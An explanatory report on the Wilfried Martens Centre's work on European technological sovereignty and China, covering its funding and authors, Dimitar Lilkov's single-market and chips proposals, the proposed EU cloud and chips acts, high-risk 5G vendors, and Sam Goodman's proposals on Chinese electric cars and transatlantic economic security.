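# The Wilfried Martens Centre on European technological sovereignty and technology competition with China

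## What is the Martens Centre, and whose views does it publish?

The Wilfried Martens Centre for European Studies is a Brussels think tank and the official political foundation of the European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right party in EU politics. It publishes on most of what concerns the party, from migration to defence. Since about 2020, a modest share of its output has dealt with technology, specifically how Europe can depend less on American and Chinese suppliers and how it should compete with China. Much of that work comes from outside authors.

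The EPP founded the centre in 2007, after a change in EU law let European parties set up their own foundations. It was first called the Centre for European Studies, and in 2014 it was renamed after Wilfried Martens, the former Belgian prime minister who founded the centre and led the EPP for many years. According to the Martens Centre's *Activity Report 2025* (2026), it had 33 member foundations and 22 partner organisations and issued 36 publications in 2025. It sorts its research into six clusters: party structures and EU institutions, economic and social policy, foreign policy, environment and energy, values and religion, and "new societal challenges". None of the clusters is dedicated to technology, which may be one reason why the relevant papers are spread across several series and editors.

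### The party, the money and the question of influence

The Wilfried Martens Centre is registered as a European political foundation, a legal status that makes it eligible for public funding. The EU authority that keeps the register, the APPF, lists the centre as affiliated to the EPP in its entry *Wilfried Martens Centre for European Studies*, with a registration decision from July 2017. Twelve party foundations were receiving money from the EU budget at the end of 2025, according to the European Parliament's *European political parties and foundations* (2026), a resolution of 16 June. EU funds may cover up to 95% of a foundation's eligible costs. Agence Europe's *MEPs in favour of EU budget covering entire budget of European political foundations* reports that a parliamentary committee voted by 40 to 6 in May 2026 to ask for a higher share. Loránt Vincze, one of the two MEPs who drafted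 the committee's text, belongs to the EPP. The full Parliament then called on the Commission to propose a ceiling of 100%.

For now the centre has to raise the rest of its funding elsewhere, and some of it comes from companies. Its largest known corporate sponsors include AT&T, Microsoft and Apple. Representatives of Microsoft and the American chip designer Qualcomm also spoke about connectivity and digital sovereignty at the centre's main Brussels conference in December 2025. These firms have an interest in how Europe treats American suppliers. That is a reason to check, in each paper, whether an author who is strict about Chinese suppliers is equally strict about American ones, though it doesn't show that a sponsor shaped any paper.

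The centre matters mainly because of the party behind it, the EPP. EPFO's *Understanding European party funding* counts 182 EPP members among the 643 MEPs who belonged to a European party in 2025. The EPP is the largest of these parties in the 720-seat Parliament. EPP politicians have held the presidency of the European Commission, which drafts nearly all EU laws, for five terms running. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technological sovereignty, is also an EPP politician, and the centre interviewed her on stage in December 2025. Roberta Metsola, the president of the Parliament, sits on the centre's executive board. The centre also helps to prepare EPP programmes and policy documents, so ideas in its papers can easily reach people who can act on them.

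The EPP's support does not guarantee that any of the centre's ideas will become law. With 182 seats, the party has about half of the 361 votes needed for a majority of the full chamber, so it needs partners, and most laws also need the agreement of national governments. Mikuláš Dzurinda, the centre's president and a former prime minister of Slovakia, writes in the activity report that its research is "directly informing the Union's strategic priorities". His examples are the centre's contributions to two defence documents, a Commission White Paper and the Defence Readiness Roadmap 2030. He also names other fields in which the centre is active, including the single market, border control and climate, but does not mention technology.

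The figures the Martens Centre publishes about itself measure attention rather than influence on laws. It counted 141 op-eds and interviews by its experts in 2025 and more than 165,000 visitors to its website, about 24% of them from the United States and 20% from Belgium. Evidence of influence on a law might be a proposal that appears first in a centre paper and later in an amendment, with someone who took part confirming the link. Overlap between a paper and a law is weak evidence by itself, because the centre's researchers and the EPP's politicians meet all the time and may well have picked up the same idea from a third party.

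### Who writes about technology and China

The staff member whose name recurs is Dimitar Lilkov, a senior research officer. The Martens Centre's *Dimitar Lilkov* page lists his fields as energy and climate, and digital policy, which includes online regulation, privacy, disinformation and technological competition with China. From 2014 to 2017 he ran the Bulgarian office of an MEP from the EPP's parliamentary group. He is not a full-time China specialist. Of the ten latest items on his page, dated from November 2025 to the end of September 2026, four concern energy or climate and three concern cyber defence or chips.

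Lilkov does much of his work on the subject as an editor. In 2025 he edited four papers by outside authors, on China's space programme, Chinese electric vehicles, EU research funding, and the reform of European data and AI law. He also edited the centre's longest recent treatment of China, Sam Goodman's *Made in China, Powered by Europe* (2026), which examines where Chinese industry still depends on European firms.

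Goodman is senior policy director at the China Strategic Risks Institute, a separate think tank, and has a background in British foreign policy. He and Andrew Yeh were guests on Lilkov's podcast in October 2024. The centre published his brief on electric vehicles in July 2025 and the long paper in May 2026. In the long paper's footnotes, Goodman cites the brief as a publication of his own institute. The analysis therefore belongs at least as much to the institute as to the EPP's foundation.

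He is typical of those who write about technology or China for the centre, few of whom are on its research staff. About ten of its 36 publications from 2025 concern these subjects, on a generous count that includes payment systems, critical minerals and trade policy. Only one of the ten, Eoin Drea's brief on trade with Japan and South Korea, comes from the research staff. Zsuzsa Anna Ferenczy, who wrote on Taiwan and Malaysia, sits on the centre's Academic Council, a panel of outside scholars and practitioners meant to keep up its research standards. The others have looser ties to the centre.

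Goodman's paper opens with a notice in which both the European Parliament and the centre decline responsibility for its facts and opinions: "Sole responsibility lies with the author of this publication." Writing that "the Martens Centre wants" one of Goodman's recommendations would therefore be wrong, or at least claim more than anyone at the centre has endorsed. But the centre chose or accepted the topic, assigned a staff editor, paid for the printing and held a launch event, so its people presumably thought the argument worth putting before the EPP.

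*Strategic Policy Recommendations for the European People's Party* (2025) is the closest thing the centre has to a house position. Six of the centre's researchers, including Lilkov, wrote it, and Dzurinda edited it. Its recommendations cover six fields and do not bind the EPP.

### Kinds of publication

The amount of work that goes into the centre's publications varies a good deal by format. Research papers are the longest and have footnotes; Goodman's 2026 paper runs to about fifty pages, with case studies, policy recommendations and an appendix. Policy briefs are shorter and make proposals on a single question, and papers in the In Brief series are shorter still. The centre's journal, *European View*, appears twice a year, with one theme per issue, and deliberately mixes academics with politicians. Presidents and prime ministers write for it regularly, so an article may be scholarship or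 a statement by someone in office.

Blog posts are quick comments on the news, published under one person's name. Staff also give quotes to newspapers. The centre collects these quotes on its website beside the research, but they contain much less argument than a paper.

Attributing views requires the most care with podcasts and videos. Lilkov presents the technology podcast *Brussels Bytes*, where he mostly interviews outsiders. An early episode was Lilkov's *Is regulating tech beyond left-right politics with Svetoslav Malinov* (2019), and later guests have talked about quantum computing, data protection and economic security. Guests speak for themselves, and neither the invitation nor the host's questions mean that the centre endorses their answers. Sometimes Lilkov is the guest. In Freudenstein and Lilkov's *The Week in 7 Questions with Dimitar Lilkov* (2021), a colleague asked him about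 Europe's digital sovereignty and China's "digital authoritarianism", and his answers were the impromptu views of a staff researcher.

### Three terms

Technological sovereignty is the EU's ability to make its own choices about key technologies without others using its dependence to coerce it. A government has more of this ability if it can drop a foreign supplier of telecoms equipment and keep the network running. "Digital sovereignty" is the same idea applied to data, cloud services and platforms. Strictly defined, neither term requires Europe to make everything itself, as long as it has a workable alternative when a supplier, or the government behind it, starts to make demands.

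Strategic autonomy is an older and broader term. It began in defence policy and means the capacity to act alone when necessary, in military matters, foreign policy, trade or energy. People in Brussels now use it very loosely. In summaries of its 2025 publications, the Martens Centre applies it to a digital euro, Ukrainian minerals, research funding, and payment systems that could withstand American financial sanctions. The last example shows that the concern is not always dependence on China.

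Economic security means protecting an economy from coercion, supply cut-offs and the loss of sensitive technology. It is the most practical of these ideas because governments have specific tools for it. Export controls require firms to get a licence before selling sensitive goods abroad. Investment screening lets governments review foreign purchases of sensitive companies and block them. The terms overlap, and authors often use them interchangeably, but the aims can conflict. For example, a country might improve its economic security by relying more heavily on a trusted ally, but lose some autonomy as a result.

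### The main works, 2020 to 2026

The list below gives the publications that bear most directly on technology and China, with the day where the centre's website supplies one.

- 2020: a paper on securing technology supply chains.
- 12 February 2021: the video interview by Freudenstein and Lilkov.
- 2023: an article by Lilkov on technological sovereignty.
- 2024: a policy brief on technology supply chains and Europe's partners.
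- 10 October 2024: a podcast with Andrew Yeh and Sam Goodman on a transatlantic approach to economic security.
- 2025: *Evaluating China's Space Capabilities and Ambitions*, an In Brief paper by Andrew Yeh and Connor Horsfall.
- 2025: *Hedging Chaos*, Drea's policy brief on trade with Japan and South Korea.
- 2025: *From Taiwan to Malaysia: The Silicon Alley of the East*, by Ferenczy.
- 2025: *Reforming the EU's GDPR and AI Act*, a policy brief by Jan Czarnocki on data protection and AI law.
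- 8 July 2025: *China's Electric Vehicle Challenge to Europe*, a policy brief by Goodman.
- 28 October 2025: *Horizon: Competitiveness*, a policy brief by Craig Willy on the EU's next research programme.
- 22 April 2026: a podcast with Zach Meyers on simpler digital rules and technological sovereignty.
- 6 May 2026: *Made in China, Powered by Europe*, the research paper by Goodman.
- 28 May 2026: a policy brief on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure building abroad.
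- 22 September 2026: *Digitalising Europe's Economy*, a paper on small and medium-sized enterprises.

The centre has produced less on China in the second half of 2026. In July it released a video conversation about Europe's efforts to deregulate with Anu Bradford, a law professor known for her work on the global reach of EU rules. On 1 September it published a blog post presenting South Korea's AI economy as a warning for Europe, and on 16 September one by Lilkov on the Commission president's annual State of the Union speech. Journalists also quoted Lilkov twice that month on weaknesses in European cyber defence. Apart from the paper on smaller firms, these are short or spoken pieces. The only one whose title refers to China is a news story of 30 September, quoting Lilkov, about Russian and Chinese cyber threats.

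On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed its Tech Sovereignty Package, a set of measures on cloud services, AI, chips and related technology. Every substantial work on China in the list is older than that, Goodman's by four weeks. This affects how the list compares with EU policy, because these authors wrote their proposals before they could see the Commission's.

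## What does it say would make Europe technologically sovereign?

The centre's most direct answer is a larger home market, which it says Europe's digital firms need more than further EU laws. Dimitar Lilkov made this case in *Technological sovereignty?* (2023), an article in the centre's journal with proposals for the Commission that would take office in 2024. He argues that sovereignty comes largely from economic strength, and warns that the EU will "find itself dwarfed by North America and Asia" unless it pools and expands its resources.

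### Scale before new rules

The EU's digital single market is meant to let digital firms and services operate across all member states under one set of rules. It covers more than 400 million people, but Lilkov argues that it is still divided along national borders because governments protect their own big companies and have different rules. He calls the resulting lack of scale the EU's "main flaw". A firm that has to adapt its service to each country spends money that an American competitor can put into its product, because the American firm has one large market from the start.

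The EU has written many laws for the online world: the GDPR on personal data, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act, which was still under negotiation when Lilkov wrote. He admires this work but has two reservations. National authorities often lack the staff to enforce the rules, as the GDPR has shown. The rules' influence abroad also depends on the importance of Europe's market. Foreign companies that want European customers adopt EU rules and often apply them elsewhere too, which Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect", but they have less reason to do so if Europe's share of the world economy shrinks. Lilkov therefore wanted the years from 2024 to 2029 to be about "deepening rather than widening", with the EU enforcing its existing laws and completing the market before adding more laws.

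The Brussels effect depends less on a strong European tech sector than he suggests. Apple follows EU law because Europeans buy iPhones, and would do so even if Europe had no technology firms. To connect the two, he must also argue that a weak digital sector holds back the whole economy. Meyers (2026) writes in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* that many economists would accept this, and that the usual explanations for Europe's low growth are slow adoption of new technology and a shortage of successful high-tech firms.

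Lilkov's own evidence is a set of indicators from about 2020 to 2023. Only 2 of the 20 largest technology companies in 2022 were European, and only 4 of the 30 best cities for start-ups were EU capitals (Berlin, Amsterdam, Paris and Stockholm). More than 60% of European companies reported difficulty filling jobs in information and communications technology. About 70% of households could get gigabit internet speeds, but the share was far lower in the countryside. His figure of €1.3 trillion, which the EU's digital targets for 2030 could supposedly generate, comes from sponsored content in Politico.

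These figures show that Europe was behind, but not that fragmentation was the cause. Germany and Italy have two of the EU's largest national markets, yet Lilkov lists them among the worst performers on basic digital skills, which a more complete single market would do little to improve. His stronger evidence is a Commission report that lists legal and economic barriers between member states among the main obstacles for start-ups.

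More recent, direct measures of Europe's dependence are no more encouraging. European providers' share of Europe's cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2025, according to *Get over your X*, a policy brief by Giorgos Verdi for the European Council on Foreign Relations. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70%. Verdi also puts the French company Mistral, Europe's main developer of large language models, at 2% of the world market. The EU accounts for less than 10% of global chip production, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026).

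### Lilkov's proposals

Lilkov's most important proposal is probably the capital markets union, a long-delayed plan to let investment move between member states as if they were one country. A growing firm could then raise large sums in Europe instead of looking for American investors. He also wants the Commission to cut red tape for small companies and to direct EU funds towards new technologies.

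Progress on capital markets and red tape has been uneven. In July 2026, Meyers still listed deeper capital markets among the EU's most needed reforms. National governments agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position for simplifying the rules on data protection, privacy and the reporting of cyber incidents, but it is not yet law, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Council's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026) shows that ministers were still discussing a "One Europe, One Market" roadmap on 3 December.

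For infrastructure, Lilkov proposes extending 5G to all populated areas faster, with equipment from trusted suppliers. He wants member states to cooperate on semiconductors to increase the EU's share of the world market and give its industries enough advanced chips. He also wants them to share resources in cloud computing and quantum technology.

His boldest idea is a European version of DARPA, the American defence agency that funds high-risk research. It would pool money, staff and technical capacity for innovation, industry and defence, and he wants it running by the late 2020s. But he gives no budget and does not explain who would run it or which existing programmes would lose money. He costs or ranks hardly any of the proposals on his list, so it is hard to tell which he would drop if the EU could afford only half.

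### American platforms and cloud

Lilkov proposes little to address Europe's dependence on American technology. He wants the EU to enforce the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms may treat competitors and users. He notes that the European Court of Justice found in 2020 that the United States did not sufficiently protect Europeans' personal data, and asks Washington for a mechanism that Europe can trust. He insists that the EU should not let the United States use talks on technology to weaken European law.

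He mentions cloud computing only in half of the sentence about sharing resources, and doesn't cover the American share of the market or what a ministry should do if its provider cut it off. He also doesn't discuss public procurement, governments' main tool for steering demand. He would keep only Chinese suppliers out of European networks.

Microsoft, one of the three big cloud providers, sponsors the centre, so this imbalance deserves attention, but it is weak evidence of influence. In 2023 the transatlantic relationship was good, and most European politicians were equally relaxed. Even two years later, ECFR wrote that European decision-makers had "only just started" to deal with their dependence on American digital technology, while worries about China were already familiar.

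### The Commission's cloud rules

The Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package covers much of what Lilkov left out. It consists of two draft laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and Chips Act 2.0, and two strategy documents, on open-source software and on digital technology in the energy system.

Part of the cloud act is close to his thinking. It would simplify permits for data centres across the EU and aims to triple their capacity within five to seven years, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The expected cost is about €200 billion, most of it from private investors.

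The rules on public procurement have no counterpart in his article. Each government would assess what could go wrong if someone interrupted a public service that runs on the cloud, or if a foreign state gained access to its data. It would then choose one of four levels of protection for that service, which RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, a commentary from the British defence think tank, describes roughly as follows:

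- Level 1: the provider keeps the data in the EU.
- Level 2: auditors examine foreign control over the provider, which must reduce the risks.
- Level 3: the provider is free of foreign control and meets EU requirements for its staff.
- Level 4: Europeans develop and control the service throughout.

The Commission could designate foreign countries whose providers may qualify for levels up to the third. Meyers expects it to designate the United States, in which case only the top level would exclude American firms outright. The Commission estimates that the rules would close 1% to 10% of government cloud contracts to non-EU providers, depending on how governments apply them. It could later extend the rules to private firms in highly critical sectors, such as energy.

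None of this is law yet. Parliament and the national governments have to agree on the text, which was still a proposal when the Parliament's researchers updated their briefing on 18 November. Several European stakeholders support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). MEPs want the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry grow, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that month. National governments may be harder to unite. An earlier EU scheme for certifying the security of cloud services stalled once sovereignty requirements conflicted with national interests, according to RUSI.

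### What the rules would cost, and what dependence costs

Meyers, research director at the Brussels think tank CERRE and the guest on the Martens Centre's April 2026 podcast, thinks the cloud act could burden the firms it might seem to favour. To win the most sensitive contracts, a European provider would have to show that no foreign company or government controls the development and maintenance of any of its software components. Few could do so today without a lot of work. American companies have more money and experience, and already sell "sovereign" versions of their services that encrypt data and keep it in Europe. They may find the lower levels easier to meet than small European rivals would.

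He also worries that companies required to buy European services might become less competitive, because those services often can't match American ones on features or value for money. So he approves of the Commission's decision to start with public contracts and leave private buyers free to choose. European cloud firms dispute his view of their services, saying their prices are competitive when customers compare like with like.

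The reply to the cost objection is that others already exploit technological dependence. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him. During negotiations over minerals, American officials threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, the satellite internet service that its army relies on. ECFR adds that the Biden administration, in its last weeks, limited how many advanced AI chips some EU countries could import, not out of hostility towards Europe but mainly to stop chips from reaching China. Shortly before Meyers wrote in July 2026, the US government barred the AI company Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos.

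Microsoft has said that it would go to court if Washington ordered it to shut down European cloud services, but an American company ultimately has to obey American law. For a defence ministry, a lower price does not justify using a service that a foreign president can shut off.

The proposed cloud act would have only a small part of the effect that either side describes. It would close off at most a tenth of government contracts, which is too few to raise costs much across the economy or to protect much. Meyers himself says a cut-off would still cause enormous disruption in everything the rules leave out. The Commission's recent tender for sovereign cloud services was also modest, at €180 million, while member states have agreements worth at least €10.8 billion with the big American providers.

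### Chips: €43 billion and a 20% target

The EU has tried industrial policy on a larger scale in semiconductors. It adopted the original Chips Act in 2023, after shortages during the pandemic had slowed European car production. The goal was to raise the EU's share of world production from roughly 10% to 20% by 2030. The act was meant to do this by funding research and trial production lines, allowing governments to subsidise plants of a kind new to Europe, and monitoring supply for signs of a crisis.

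Lilkov wrote that European leaders had "dedicated" €43 billion to this effort, but that figure was the public investment the act was supposed to bring about. The Commission controlled only €4.5 billion of it, according to *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026) from Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank. Most of the rest depended on subsidies from national governments. By Bruegel's count, the Commission had approved €13.75 billion of these by December 2025. By then, Intel had cancelled its planned factory in Magdeburg, the act's intended flagship, and its chief executive blamed a lack of firm customers.

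The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, concluded in 2025 that the strategy was "very unlikely to be sufficient" to reach the 20% target. It also criticised the Commission for not properly assessing the act's likely effects in advance and for never evaluating a 2013 chip strategy that had also missed its goals. That September all 27 member states called the target unrealistic.

The act did achieve something. Lotito, in *The European Chips Act*, a July 2026 briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission had approved subsidies for 11 projects worth more than €32 billion in public and private money, and that annual investment was about five times as high as before. But most of the plants were not yet producing. Modelling in the Commission's evaluation suggests that EU capacity will grow by 38% by 2030, about as fast as capacity in the rest of the world, which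 would leave the European share at about 8%. (The target counts the value of production and the projection counts capacity, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

This record partly weakens Lilkov's case for a larger share of the world market and plenty of advanced chips. European demand comes mostly from carmakers and industrial firms, which mainly use older chips. But he also asked member states to coordinate better, and Bruegel gives poor coordination as one of the main reasons for the act's weak results.

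Chips Act 2.0 would replace the 2023 law and try to correct it. It would help chip buyers combine their orders and would use public procurement to create demand, so that new plants have customers. Subsidies could also go to chip design, materials, equipment and packaging (giving finished chips their casing and connections), and permits would come faster. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?* warns that the new act may again attempt too much with too little money, especially in advanced chips. The proposal is before the Parliament's industry committee. The European Committee of the Regions, the EU's advisory assembly of regions, adopted an opinion on 2 December 2026 asking for simpler procedures, according to its *Chips Act 2.0*.

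### A European stack, or a few things nobody can do without

Lilkov wants Europe to be stronger in nearly everything digital. Other writers on sovereignty are more selective, and they disagree about what to select.

One camp wants a "EuroStack", a layered set of European technologies in which AI runs on cloud services, which in turn run on chips. Building all of it would be ruinously expensive, so ECFR argues for "just enough" capacity in the four areas where it thinks foreign pressure would hurt most: space, chips, cloud and AI. European technology would come first in defence and public administration, while schools, farms and hotels could keep using American products.

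The brief is much more specific about cloud computing than Lilkov is. It would make European providers compulsory for sensitive government uses and set quotas for buying European in public procurement. It would also bring the dominant American providers under the strictest part of the Digital Markets Act and ban the fees customers pay to move their data elsewhere. But even "just enough" would require much more spending. For space alone, Verdi wants public funding to rise from less than €12 billion a year to €60 billion.

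Bruegel takes the opposite view, at least for chips. It argues that Europe can't make everything at home, because leading-edge production depends on supplier networks and engineering know-how that Asia has built up over decades. Owning factories is also not enough. In autumn 2025 European carmakers panicked when China blocked exports of Nexperia chips, which were made as wafers in Hamburg but cut and packaged in Dongguan. Bruegel says Europe should instead become indispensable by controlling a few inputs that other countries can't do without, such as the chip-making machines of the Dutch firm ASML. Anyone who wanted to put pressure on Europe would then have to expect retaliation, and would have a commercial interest in keeping it supplied.

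Meyers extends this reasoning to digital technology in general. He would rather see Europe lead in some future technologies than copy American services.

Indispensability has its own problems. ASML depends on American suppliers that remain subject to American law (Insisa 2026, *Beyond the European Chips Act*), so Europe doesn't fully control even its strongest source of leverage. Europe would also have to be willing to use that leverage, and ECFR considers retaliation against Washington improbable while Europe relies on the United States for its defence. If deterrence fails, a Dutch monopoly on lithography won't help a hospital that has lost its cloud provider. Some version of ECFR's "just enough" seems hard to avoid for a small number of essential services.

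Both camps accept much of Lilkov's agenda. ECFR wants uniform company rules across the EU and more venture capital, and Meyers ranks deeper capital markets and easier expansion across borders well above any procurement rule. But this might not be enough. Completing the single market would take years, and customers might still prefer American providers because they offer everything from storage to AI tools in one place, while European providers offer only some of these services.

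But his argument about scale does expose a weakness in the EuroStack. According to Meyers, when national governments have tried similar cloud schemes, the largest countries have favoured their own providers. If they do the same with contracts reserved for European providers, the money will support a French cloud, a German cloud and perhaps an Italian one, each too small to compete with Amazon.

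## How does it want to secure technology supply chains, and with which partners?

The centre's distrust of Chinese suppliers is partly about political freedom. In his 2020 research paper *Made in China*, Lilkov examines "digital authoritarianism", the use of digital technology to watch and control a population. He argues that the Chinese state has made harsh surveillance and censorship a permanent part of government and controls nearly all political debate online. Its Social Credit System extends this control by combining data from several government sources, and can be used to sanction people and shame them publicly. He describes the system as relying more on linked official records than on AI.

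The Chinese state that censors its citizens also subsidises its technology companies, shields them from foreign competition and helps them win markets abroad, and its methods of control spread to other countries. Censorship in China therefore becomes a problem for European buyers, because a city that orders cheap cameras or network equipment may be dealing with a company that the Chinese government built up and can still direct.

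On AI, Lilkov's main demand was that the EU protect its citizens by law from abuses of facial recognition and other advanced systems. In *Europe and the Digital Cold War* (September 2020), he wrote that Chinese surveillance technology had reached more than 80 countries, some of them in the EU, and warned of a race to the bottom in AI-enhanced surveillance. More recent work supports him. Weber's 2025 report, *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, finds that China stands out for the amount and variety of data it tries to collect for social control, at home and abroad. The Lowy Institute calls China the world's leading exporter of AI-powered surveillance, with companies such as Huawei and Hikvision supplying "safe city" projects from South-East Asia to Africa. Since February 2025, the EU has banned nearly all real-time facial recognition in public spaces.

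In 2020, Lilkov also criticised Silicon Valley's "data monopolies" and Palantir's surveillance contracts with the US government, but the protective measures he proposed were aimed mostly at China.

### Networks, takeovers, exports and apps

Most of these measures appear in Lilkov's 2023 article on the single market. His *Reinforcing European Economic Security and Cyber Resilience*, published a year later, explains how several of them work.

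The best-known measure is keeping high-risk vendors out of 5G. Telecoms suppliers often maintain equipment and update its software for years after selling it, so a government with power over a supplier could use that access to spy on traffic or disrupt the network. The EU's 5G toolbox of 2020 advised member states to limit this risk, and the Commission later named Huawei and ZTE as suppliers to avoid. But the advice was not binding, and by early 2024 only 10 EU countries had excluded risky suppliers. Lilkov warned that others might become locked in to a single vendor. A 2026 proposal to revise EU cybersecurity rules could make exclusion compulsory. Member states would have three years to comply with a Commission blacklist, according to BISI's *EU's Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology*. The blacklist would probably include Huawei and ZTE.

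Investment screening covers foreign ownership of companies and infrastructure. In 2016 Chinese companies bought the German robot maker Kuka and a majority of the Greek port of Piraeus, and in 2019 the EU adopted a common framework for reviewing such deals. Other member states can comment on a purchase and the Commission can give an opinion, but the host country decides. In the figures Lilkov cites, governments blocked 1% of transactions and attached conditions to 9%. Most foreign investment is harmless, so these low shares don't prove that governments were lax. The bigger weakness was that countries could choose whether to screen at all. In December 2025 Parliament and national governments agreed to tighten the rules, PubAffairs Bruxelles reports, though foreign companies that build new factories instead of buying existing firms still pose a problem.

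Export controls cover "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. Lilkov worries that the Dutch faced this pressure alone, although the whole EU had an interest in the outcome, and he wants member states to decide together. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the older international forum for export controls, can't serve this purpose because Russia belongs to it and blocks updates.

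He also wants export controls to protect human rights, but Europe, like China, exports technology used for digital repression. EU rules already require governments to consider a buyer's human rights record before licensing surveillance technology, as Human Rights Watch (2026) explains. Companies may need a licence even for products that are not on the control list. Yet Human Rights Watch found serious flaws in how governments apply these rules, and European companies have continued to sell to abusive customers.

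Lilkov asks member states to enforce rules at universities on conflicts of interest and on disclosing who pays for research with Chinese partners. Disclosure lets a university judge who is likely to benefit from the results without stopping the project. The EU has since adopted a recommendation on research security, under which institutions should assess the risks of foreign partnerships. The EU can't do much more than recommend, because research and education are mainly national responsibilities.

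The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in late 2024, requires manufacturers of connected devices, such as doorbells and baby monitors, to design them securely and supply security updates. Lilkov supported the law but points out that good cybersecurity doesn't guarantee that the manufacturer is trustworthy. A camera can pass every technical test and still send its recordings to a company that has to obey the Chinese government.

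His proposal on apps needs the most work. He wants the EU to be able to sanction or ban foreign apps that serve as tools for surveillance or political propaganda, and in 2024 he suggested that the Commission could label some apps "malign". But he doesn't define the standard an app would have to fail, and he doesn't provide for an appeal. Investigators could at least check for spyware by examining what an app does, but propaganda is a matter of opinion, and banning apps for their political content would be hard to reconcile with his criticism of Chinese censorship.

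EU officials have moved towards his diagnosis. In December 2025 the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief set out the areas where economic security needs the most urgent action. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, notes that Chinese technology is prominent in all of them.

### Two red lines for Chinese electric cars

Goodman (2025), in *China's Electric Vehicle Challenge to Europe*, applies similar reasoning to a consumer product. He proposes two "red lines", on data security and joint ventures, as conditions for Chinese cars to stay in the European market.

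An electric car gathers location, voice and camera data. Its cellular module, which connects it to mobile networks, sends the data to servers that the manufacturer can access. Chinese firms had 63% of the world market for these modules in 2022. Chinese law obliges companies to help the security services and forbids them to reveal how much they help. Inspections offer limited protection, because a manufacturer could add spyware later in a routine software update.

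Goodman therefore wants every electric car in the EU to store its data in a sovereign European cloud. Approved commercial providers would store the data until such a cloud exists. The modules would have to come from European companies. Any foreign manufacturer that investigators found sending data out of the EU in breach of the GDPR would face an automatic ban.

This evidence concerns what Chinese law and hardware make possible. Goodman wants the authorities to find out whether carmakers are secretly transferring European data. His comparison with China's own conduct is more persuasive. Chinese authorities kept Teslas out of some cities, military sites and government buildings, and regulators relented in 2024 only after Tesla agreed to use software from the Chinese company Baidu. He also describes large data leaks at Volkswagen, Toyota and Mercedes-Benz, which are a good reason to apply the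 storage rule to all manufacturers, as he proposes.

The red line on joint ventures would subject Chinese manufacturers to the kind of terms that China long imposed on European carmakers. They would have to accept rules on local ownership and local parts, and hand over technology by a set date or leave the market. But Goodman argues for much of the paper that they will never share it. Chinese law restricts what they may pass on, and Putailai cancelled a battery plant in Sweden after the government imposed strict conditions. If he is right, his timetable would shut them out of the market once the deadline passed.

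He prefers joint ventures with Japanese and South Korean battery makers, which still had nearly a quarter of the world market in 2024. He also proposes capping Chinese producers at less than 10% of EU electric car sales. Their share was about 8% in 2024, or far more counting Teslas and European brands made in China. He cites as a precedent the limits that Japanese and Korean carmakers once accepted on their exports to Europe, but World Trade Organization rules have since prohibited such voluntary restraints.

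Goodman says tariffs alone won't save the industry, and officials in Brussels seem to have reached the same view. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Watching China in Europe* (2025), the EU's tariffs on Chinese electric cars had become a cautionary tale a year after they were imposed, because the case had divided the EU and hurt European carmakers as much as Chinese ones. Bruegel (2025) gives more weight to what Europe would lose by keeping Chinese companies out. European manufacturers can't yet supply enough affordable electric cars, so Chinese cars and factories help cut emissions, though they also bring industrial and security risks.

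### The 2024 plan for working with Washington

The centre makes its fullest case for an American partnership in *Building a Transatlantic Approach to Economic Security*, a brief from September 2024. Yeh and Goodman (2024) argue that Europe and the United States face the same problems: dependence on Chinese supplies, Chinese overproduction and China's progress in critical technologies. About 70% of the solar capacity the EU installed in 2022 used modules from China. Yet the two governments had responded to these problems differently in four areas.

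The Biden administration's Inflation Reduction Act offered $369 billion for clean energy and climate measures, including an estimated $43 billion for manufacturing. The EU's Net-Zero Industry Act mostly promised faster permits and more favourable procurement rules. It contained no direct subsidies for manufacturers, while national governments paid whatever aid they could afford.

Washington also used tax credits to diversify supply. It denied them to electric cars with too many Chinese components, which gave manufacturers a reason to buy parts elsewhere. The EU left most decisions of this kind to member states, which had different priorities. Hungary, for example, was reportedly considering using EU funds to help the Chinese carmaker BYD build its first European factory.

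The United States and the EU differed even more on tariffs. In May 2024 the United States raised tariffs on Chinese steel, chips, batteries, minerals and solar cells, and quadrupled its tariff on electric cars to 100%. The EU had acted only on electric cars, with tariffs of 17% to 38%. The consultancy Rhodium Group estimated that a tariff of at least 50% would be needed to make exporting Chinese electric cars to Europe unprofitable.

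The US already barred Americans from buying securities in Chinese companies linked to the military or surveillance, and was preparing to limit investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI. The EU was still asking for comments on whether to control outbound investment.

Yeh and Goodman make five recommendations:

1. The Commission should coordinate investment in green manufacturing with the United States, the rest of the G7 and partners in the Indo-Pacific. Vietnam and Malaysia could host early stages of solar production, and non-Chinese companies could build battery factories.
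2. It should expand the Minerals Security Partnership, a US-led group that supports mining and recycling projects, to do more refining. The EU and the United States should also agree on common standards for car batteries and their recycling, while the European Parliament investigates forced labour in mineral supply chains.
3. The two sides should hold a summit on economic security within the new Commission's first year, and EU trade and competition officials should join the annual EU–US dialogue on China. Beforehand, the Commission should consider a "Buy European" condition for EU subsidies, as a prelude to talks on European companies' access to IRA money and a common subsidy scheme.
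4. The Commission should investigate whether Chinese cars send data to China, and review its car tariffs within a year in consultation with Washington. It should also consider rules on ownership, data and local parts for joint ventures. Parliament should hold hearings on the risks to the car industry.
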